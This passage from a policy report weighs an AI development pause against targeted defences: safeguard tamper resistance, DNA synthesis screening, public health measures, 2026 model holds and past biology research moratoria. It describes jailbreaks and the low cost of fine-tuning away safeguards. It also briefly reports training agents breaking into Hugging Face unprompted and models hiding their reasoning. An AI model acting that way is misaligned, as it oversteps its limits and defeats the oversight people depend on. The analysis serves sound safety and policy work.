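Classifiers, account monitoring and vetting all run on the developer's systems, so none applies to a model that people have downloaded. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that people can remove built-in safeguards with little money or effort, and that some weaken them by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. They propose that developers publish weights only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

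Researchers are trying to make safeguards that survive such changes, a property they call tamper resistance. They often measure it by how many steps of further training a model withstands before a dangerous ability returns. Ordinary refusal training fails after a few steps. TAR, a method from 2024, withstood hundreds of steps on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Filtering the training data has worked much better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training models with about 7 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on such text, and filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. That still seems to be the best published result. But the models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering would do less against an attacker who already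 has the right papers or a search tool.

Ten thousand steps on a model this small cost perhaps $200 in computing, which would not deter anyone who can afford laboratory equipment. The cost is also likely to fall. The cost of training a model to a given capability falls about 18-fold every two years. If the cost of removing a safeguard fell as fast, it would have to be about $760,000 today to still be $10,000 in three years. Each step costs more on larger models, but they may also need fewer steps to relearn what is missing, and nobody appears to have published the net effect. Whatever it costs to remove, a safeguard can stop an attacker only until they can train or download an equivalent model without it.

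### Which attackers get through?

The safeguards on closed models in late 2026 probably stop most people who have little skill and only a few accounts. They slow down organised criminals, who can buy or steal more accounts but lose time with each ban. Many of these criminals will switch to a weaker model, as the covert platform did for its biology questions.

Experts with a plausible research purpose are harder to stop. Fable's broad biology block keeps the model's best help from them, but also from honest scientists. Once scientists can get access to Mythos through vetting, protection depends on whether the vetting can identify the rare person who plans an attack. A pause would deny that person the next model, which is an advantage over vetted access, but only while nobody else builds an equivalent.

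Safeguards do not stop a government that steals the weights, or anyone who waits for an open-weight model of the same ability, which at the recent pace takes four to seven months. A pause would leave thieves with no newer model to steal. A worldwide pause could also lengthen the wait for open-weight models, but so could an international rule against publishing the weights of models above a set danger threshold. Such a rule would be about as hard to negotiate as a worldwide pause, but it would let companies keep training new models and selling access to them with safeguards.

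## Can DNA synthesis screening and public health defences do it more cheaply?

An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards, or downloads a model that has none, usually still has to make the pathogen. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, points out that making one takes synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI has not yet removed those barriers. Governments can raise the barriers further and prepare for outbreaks so that an attack kills fewer people. If such measures contain the danger, the third premise of the argument for a pause is false even if the models' safeguards fail.

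### How DNA companies check their orders

Biologists usually order long stretches of DNA from companies, which make the molecules from the sequences they are sent. After scientists used chemical synthesis to make poliovirus in 2002, private companies began trying to prevent misuse, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

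A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Legitimate orders can also produce a match, because a vaccine researcher may need part of a dangerous virus, and harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. Staff therefore look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. A company that screens may lose orders to a competitor that doesn't. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning down revenue.

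Screening is attractive because many attackers would have to go through it. According to *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy from the American think tank IFP, almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and only a few companies and countries make complex genes.

Effective screening at one stage can offset nearly all of an attacker's gain from AI. In the earlier four-stage example, a model that raised an attacker's chance at every stage from 50 to 90 per cent raised his overall chance from 6 to 66 per cent. If screening then cut his chance of acquiring the materials to 10 per cent, his overall chance would fall to 7 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). But screening would not affect attackers who don't need to order DNA, such as someone who steals a natural pathogen from a laboratory.

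### Where dangerous orders get through

Some DNA synthesis companies do not screen orders, and others screen them badly. IFP reports that in several studies, red teams obtained hazardous sequences by ordering from such companies. It estimates that about 80 per cent of companies must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, and that this is enough only if attackers cannot tell which companies screen.

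*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) proposes similar targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those did it well, a company picked at random would catch a dangerous order 72 per cent of the time. An attacker who needed three such orders from three different companies would get them all about 2 per cent of the time (0.28^3). But an attacker who knew which companies did not screen would get all three every time. Much of the protection therefore depends on attackers not knowing which companies these are, and competitors, customers and former employees could tell them.

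Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, create another gap in screening. Once a laboratory owns one, no outside company sees what it makes unless the machine cannot run without a check.

A third problem is that AI can design sequences that do the same thing as a known toxin but look different. A Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz tested this in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used freely available protein-design tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins, then ran the DNA sequences for the new versions through the screening software that companies use. The software did not detect them reliably, though some programs caught far more than others. The team then worked with the developers to fix the software. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an unreviewed wiki and so a weak source, puts detection after the fix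 at about 97 per cent. Detection improved most for the designs most likely to still work.

The remaining 3 per cent matters because an attacker can generate thousands of designs, but he would have to make and test them to learn which still worked. The researchers assessed this only by computer and never made the proteins. Toxins also cannot spread from person to person, and redesigning a whole virus to evade screening and still spread is much harder. The study is therefore better evidence that screening software needs constant updating than that screening is hopeless.

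Attackers might also split a dangerous sequence into pieces that look harmless on their own. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* recommends a central system to detect suspicious patterns across different companies' orders, which a company checking only its own orders cannot do.

### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

In the United States, the binding rules apply to anyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences. Under a national screening policy issued by the White House on 5 November 2026 and described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence), report suspicious orders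 and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards body, will now test suppliers and screening software. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution.

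Private companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes health department guidance that covers them too, but it consists only of recommendations. The new policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, a later administration could revise it, and NIST's work depends on available funding.

A Senate bill from January 2026 would close most of this gap. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the bill would require every company that sells to American customers to do screening, with audits and adversarial tests. A House bill followed in August. Panjabi said in October that the Senate bill had not moved since January. NTI now wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which starts in January 2027.

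The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. American rules could matter in both places, because foreign companies want American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks this incentive may spread screening abroad without a treaty.

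### What the forecasters assumed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* roughly estimates how much these measures could achieve. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

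The institute asked for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change if AI reached certain capabilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions. The median expert answered as follows:

| Scenario | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
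| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on the models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

With the precautions, the experts' median estimate falls to 0.4 per cent from 1.25 per cent, not from 1.5. On these medians, the precautions would remove about 89 per cent of the risk that AI added, or 0.85 of 0.95 percentage points. This evidence against a pause is less strong than it looks, because the precautions are demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts to assume that frontier models had closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, and that major economies required DNA companies to screen both orders and customers.

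Neither condition holds in December 2026. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and neither American nor British law requires every DNA company to screen. The survey therefore suggests that a full set of targeted measures could achieve most of what a pause would, but not that screening alone could.

The estimates are also only opinions about a rare event. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Doing well on a test is not the same as making a virus, so the risk did not necessarily jump to 1.5 per cent at that point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, the superforecasters predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial better than the specialists did, so specialist knowledge may not help much with such forecasts. Human-caused epidemics could also result from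 laboratory accidents, not just attacks.

### Defences that work after an attack

Early detection, protective equipment, vaccines and cleaner air would limit the damage after someone has released a pathogen, when screening can no longer help. These defences would also help in a natural pandemic, so governments have reason to pay for them even if no attack happens.

Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, finding an outbreak 16 days sooner means finding it at a sixteenth of the size. Monitoring sewage and testing hospital patients can both help, but health agencies need to run them continuously, since an attack could come at any time.

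Protective equipment is probably the quickest of these defences to put in place. At an assumed price of $30 each, reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, plus storage and replacement parts. Manufacturers could fill such a stockpile over months or a few years, but only if governments ordered it before an outbreak made everyone else want masks too. A well-fitting respirator also works against an airborne virus that nobody has identified.

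Vaccines take longer because somebody has to identify the threat first. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. In September 2021 the White House proposed a plan to cut that time to 100 days and to make enough vaccine for the whole American population within 130 days. It priced the plan, which also covered treatments, tests and monitoring, at $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, or $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. Even 100 days would be slow against a virus that spread as quickly as COVID-19 and killed far more of the people it infected.

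Filters, better ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light remove or kill airborne germs whatever their genetic sequence. They work without a diagnosis and with little cooperation from the people they protect. But installing them in schools, offices, hospitals and public transport would take years, and they would need maintenance afterwards. They would also do much less against diseases spread by touch or food.

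A 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, discussed in the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while a health service has to prepare for many. Defences that work against almost any airborne germ are therefore more valuable than a vaccine against a particular one.

### RAND's nine layers

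RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (2026) combines nine measures, assuming that attackers could get round any one of them. It considers events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused 7 million confirmed deaths. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) lists the strategy's four aims: controlling access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, spotting signs of misuse early, and deterring attackers.

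Using many layers helps because each can stop some of the attackers who get past the others. In an invented example, if each of nine measures independently stopped 30 per cent of the attackers who reached it, only 4 per cent of attackers would get past them all (0.7^9). In practice the measures are not independent. A government with its own laboratories, data and DNA machines could bypass several at once, while a lone amateur might fail at the first.

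RAND's approach would also burden some scientists. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that most biological data is freely available, and she wants tiered access so that legitimate scientists can use the most dangerous datasets. Some would have to ask permission for data they can now download, and their work could suffer if approvals were slow.

RAND counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, since an attack looks less worthwhile if the target can contain it. *Deterrence by Resilience*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, bases a national strategy on the same idea. Deterrence should work best on governments and groups with political aims. It is less reliable against a doomsday cult, which might attack anyway, but good masks and vaccines would still save lives if it did.

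### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use frontier AI for defence. The launch text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes an independent non-profit that will begin by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The government will provide £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million in computing, credits for using their models, trusted access and technical support rather than cash. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports another £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures.

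The lab is too new to have results, but its plans illustrate a drawback of a pause, because a halt to training would leave it working with today's models instead of better ones. The drawback may be small at first, since clinical trials and manufacturing take up much of the time needed to produce a vaccine, and a better model might shorten them only a little. But if AI became good at designing vaccines against unfamiliar viruses, a pause would delay one of the few defences made for that threat.

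### How these measures compare with a pause

The table compares DNA screening and public health defences with a worldwide pause that governments managed to enforce.

| | DNA screening for all buyers | Public health defences | Worldwide pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Slightly dearer and slower DNA orders | Billions of dollars a year | Lost benefits from better models in every field |
| Speed | Probably 2028 or later in the United States | Months to years for masks, years for air cleaning | Quick once agreed, but agreement could take years |
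| Lone attackers | Stops many who need to order DNA | Limits the harm they do | Denies them better models, but not today's |
| States | Does little if they make their own DNA | Limits the harm they do | Works only if they comply |
| After open models spread | Still works if the software keeps up | Still works | Cannot recall the models |

Screening would be much cheaper than a pause, even on pessimistic assumptions. If it added 5 per cent to the price of synthetic DNA, a laboratory that spent $20,000 a year on it would pay another $1,000. Public health defences cost far more than screening but, unlike a pause, they would also save lives in natural pandemics.

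The best argument against relying on screening is that binding rules may come too late. NTI wants a new law to give the Commerce Department a year to write them. If Congress passed one in March 2027, the rules could arrive in March 2028, about 15 months from now. At the recent pace, open-weight models would match today's best closed models within four to seven months. For at least eight months, an attacker could download such a model and order DNA from an American company that had no legal duty to check him. Transformer also warns that governments are not on track to improve screening enough before high-risk models become widely available.

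A pause at the frontier would not close that gap, because open-weight developers would keep catching up. A worldwide pause that also stopped those developers could close it and hold back more dangerous models until screening was ready, but getting governments to agree on one could easily take longer than passing a screening law. Congress could also give the Commerce Department less than a year, and DNA companies could start screening every order now, as many already do.

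Neither screening nor a pause offers much protection against a government that has its own DNA synthesis machines and trained virologists and is willing to break agreements. Such a government might not need AI. Respirators and clean air would protect people from an airborne virus equally well whether it was released by that government or by a lone attacker using an open-weight model.

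## What happened when frontier models were held back over misuse in 2026?

AI companies and the US government held back several frontier models in 2026 because of what attackers might do with them. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to defenders through Project Glasswing. OpenAI and Google later restricted some of their models, and in June the Commerce Department used an export order to require restrictions. These cases are the closest we have to a real test of slowing AI over misuse, but almost all of them were holds on release, and the developers mostly kept building their next models in the meantime.

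### The June export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon's researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of this almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass, but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called the administration.

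The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes and offered no details of the threat. Anthropic refused, and the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

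*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

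### How much danger did the bypass add?

If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk. The company found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws Fable 5 had identified for Amazon. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have downloaded Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, and found the same flaws.

Anthropic had a large financial stake in that conclusion, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The main outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who is not fully independent because she reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to Fortune (2026), she wrote that the technique amounted to three words, "Fix this code." She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask all the time, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Amazon has not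 explained its side, beyond saying that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

The government seems to have worried less about the flaws in the report than about future jailbreaks. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* says officials were convinced that jailbreaks unlocking the model's more dangerous abilities were imminent. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the bypass or pausing access.

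Anthropic's comparison does not fully answer this worry. Even Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon, so the task was too easy to show what a completely jailbroken Fable 5 could do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. But Amazon's method was weak evidence that attackers were about to gain access to those abilities, because it worked only on a borderline task. The UK AI Security Institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak was a better reason for concern.

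The bypass may also not have been the real or only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 the administration had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Giving a powerful hacking model to a hostile state would be a serious misuse risk, but cutting off one customer would have dealt with it. A source close to Anthropic says it had already cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

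### What the order bought and what it cost

The order led to a classifier that targets a method of little use to attackers, and to a closer working relationship between the government and Anthropic. It does not appear to have led to any software patches. A more useful result may be the scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's bypass would presumably score low on the first measure. If officials had had such a scale in June, they would have had good grounds to ask for a fix and leave the model running.

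Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days. The loss of Mythos 5 was harder to justify. From 12 to 26 June, the order blocked access for the defenders it was meant for, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the order ended. The defenders could presumably still use Mythos Preview, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. The new classifier's false alarms also made Fable 5 less useful for defence.

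Other companies now had to guess what the government might do to them. A person familiar with the order told Axios it was "a de-facto licensing regime". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems.

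Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that if a company finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model, its executives may hesitate to tell a government that responds with sudden bans. Officials could then lose time they need to prepare vaccines and protective equipment.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is probably right if a single narrow jailbreak is enough to suspend a model, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks. A company that could never release new models would have much less reason to train them, although it could still use them internally. A strict enough rule about release could therefore lead to a pause in development. The June order ended too soon to show whether that would happen.

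### GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that around 20 organisations were approved. According to The Next Web (2026), this was the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. The government reportedly approved customers one by one.

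The aim was to let American intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model, according to TechSpot's summary of a report in The Information. OpenAI complied but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026).

Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials lifted the restrictions at the end of June, so the government's hold lasted only days. That might be enough time to find an obvious problem with the safeguards, but hardly enough for 20 organisations to find flaws in their software, write patches and get users to install them. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published what they learned. The harm from the delay was probably small too, because OpenAI had planned to release the model widely within weeks.

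### The hold on Astra

OpenAI's hold on GPT-6 Astra went further by stopping some work on the model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

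On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating but judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past this layer of protection fell by about four fifths, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. OpenAI also applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky. It first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later.

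It is hard to say how much of this improvement required the delay. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards with each model since February and would probably have improved them again anyway. It is also unclear whether the delay was needed to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra found them during OpenAI's ordinary testing of the model's abilities, and OpenAI was reporting them to the maintainers, which could lead to patches.

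The safeguards also inconvenienced users after release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they can slow or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of this disruption comes from monitoring the model itself for unauthorised actions, which would be unnecessary if Astra were reliably obedient.

### Pauses over what the agents did

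OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training that summer was separate from the hold on Astra. It applied to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. But according to *Path to Astra*, which is clearer about the order of events, OpenAI paused the training after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, to secure the systems in which it trains models. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August while it set stricter safety and security requirements.

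Nobody had told those agents to attack Hugging Face. If models reliably followed instructions, OpenAI would have had little reason to fear that one would break out during training, so we can learn almost nothing about misuse from this pause. The same is true of OpenAI's decision in September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which KTVU attributes to concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

Even the hold on Astra was only partly about misuse. OpenAI says it had to guard against both malicious users and a model acting on its own. Isolating the test environments, for example, mostly serves to contain the model. If Astra had been obedient, OpenAI would still have wanted protection against theft and better safeguards on users' requests, but it could probably have let more internal work continue.

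This also makes the cost hard to assign. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its research systems, and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors. Much of that expense is a response to misalignment, so it would be unfair to count it as a cost of preventing misuse.

### Later holds at Google and Anthropic

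On 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. It gave the model first to vetted cybersecurity experts. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, early testers had already found a critical flaw that could expose sensitive personal information, in software that hospitals around the world use. Google says earlier frontier models had missed the flaw.

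If that is right, the hospital flaw is a good example of what a release hold can achieve, since the software's maker can fix it before attackers have Argon. But Google also designed Argon for legal and financial work, and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* notes that Google gave no date for a public release. Lawyers and accountants therefore had to wait because hackers might misuse the model. Anthropic avoided most of this problem with Fable 5 by releasing the model with dangerous subjects blocked.

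In November Anthropic paused general releases over misuse and, separately, delayed training its next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects. According to Johnson, Amodei told readers he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. The training delay slowed development, but it had two aims, and only one of them, protecting the weights, would still matter if models were obedient. Anthropic has not said how long it would have delayed training for that purpose alone.

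Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI think their unreleased models may become too capable to release safely, according to an Axios report summarised in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. They, too, worry mainly about control, fearing that models will hide their reasoning and ignore instructions. Some question whether training should continue before better safety methods exist.

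### Did any hold slow development over misuse?

The table sorts the holds by what they stopped and by whether the reason for them would still apply if models were obedient. The last column is a judgment, because the companies often gave several reasons at once.

| Hold | What stopped | Would the reason remain with obedient models? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | All use at first | Yes |
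| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | General release | Yes |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | Some training, for two weeks | Mostly not |
| Astra, August | Some internal work, and release | Partly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | General release | Yes |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November | General release | Yes |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Start of training, for at least six weeks | Partly |

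The holds that were clearly about misuse all restricted release or use. Astra is the best example of misuse risk slowing development, but OpenAI stopped only the work that didn't meet its security requirements, and it let that work resume as its systems met them.

A hold of a few weeks at one company is also too small to show what a general pause would do. OpenAI's rivals did not have to stop when it held back work on Astra. A 25-day delay would push back an open model as capable as Astra by at most about that long, and only if its developers needed to copy from Astra.

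## How were other dangerous dual-use technologies restricted?

Scientists or governments have stopped some biological research at least four times since 1974, and these cases are better examples of long halts than the AI holds of 2026. Governments have also had to decide how to handle nuclear power, industrial chemistry and encryption, which people could use for weapons or crime. No society in these cases halted an entire general technology over the risk of misuse. The halts covered particular kinds of experiment, and accidents were usually the main worry. Where misuse was the main worry, governments let the technology grow and restricted particular weapons, materials or exports.

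### Recombinant DNA, 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species (recombinant DNA) and grow them in bacteria, but they did not know whether the altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to stop two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria a kind of drug resistance that their species did not already have, and the second as joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy.

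The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory hygiene, while the riskiest needed air locks, filtered exhaust and showers. Researchers would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The statement deferred only a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

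The Asilomar statement on recombinant DNA does not mention weapons. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* notes that Matthew Meselson, a pioneering molecular biologist and expert on biological warfare, did not attend the conference. Containment works against accidents because nobody is trying to defeat it, but someone who wants to release a pathogen can carry it out through the air lock.

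The pause led the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to issue safety guidelines for the research it funds. The guidelines have lasted about 50 years, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) only now proposes replacing them.

### Bird flu, 2012

In late 2011 an American advisory board reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. The papers described how to make it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board, at least at first, worried mainly about misuse of the published methods and less about accidents. It advised the journals to leave out key details.

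In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

This halt came closest to a pause over misuse, but it did little to prevent misuse. The board reversed its advice in March, and the journals published both papers in full while the experiments were still on hold, so any would-be attacker could read the methods. The pause was more useful for making rules. In February 2013 the US health department set conditions for funding such work, including that the altered virus could also arise naturally. Epstein calls this last condition the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a pathogen that would almost certainly never exist unless scientists built it protects nobody and adds a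 new danger.

### Two American funding pauses

In 2014, American government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and accidentally contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October, the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said the pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017.

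A new review process replaced the pause. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* quotes Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who would have liked to see the process working before the pause ended. Epstein found that the health department reviewed only four projects in the next seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of this research escaped review, so the three-year pause had not produced a system that clearly worked.

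In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt, telling the health department to suspend dangerous gain-of-function experiments until officials had written a permanent policy (Reason, 2025). They had 120 days to write it but took more than 14 months. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the halt suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to pathogens.

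In July 2026, the U.S. Government issued a permanent policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal funding for seven kinds of work, from making a pathogen more transmissible to recreating an extinct one. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspensions would remain in place until the agency had its own rules for applying the policy.

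Even some people who wanted stricter controls dislike the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thinks the rules could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology, whose members do this kind of research, is more critical. It says that shutting down research in some of the broadly defined categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM 2026).

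The policy has two gaps that bear on AI. It does not restrict privately funded research, and doing so would take new legislation. It also exempts purely computational work unless a listed foreign country or institution is involved, so an American scientist may use software to design a new biological agent that the government would refuse to pay anyone to make.

### Mirror bacteria, 2024

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could cause fatal infections and spread through the environment.

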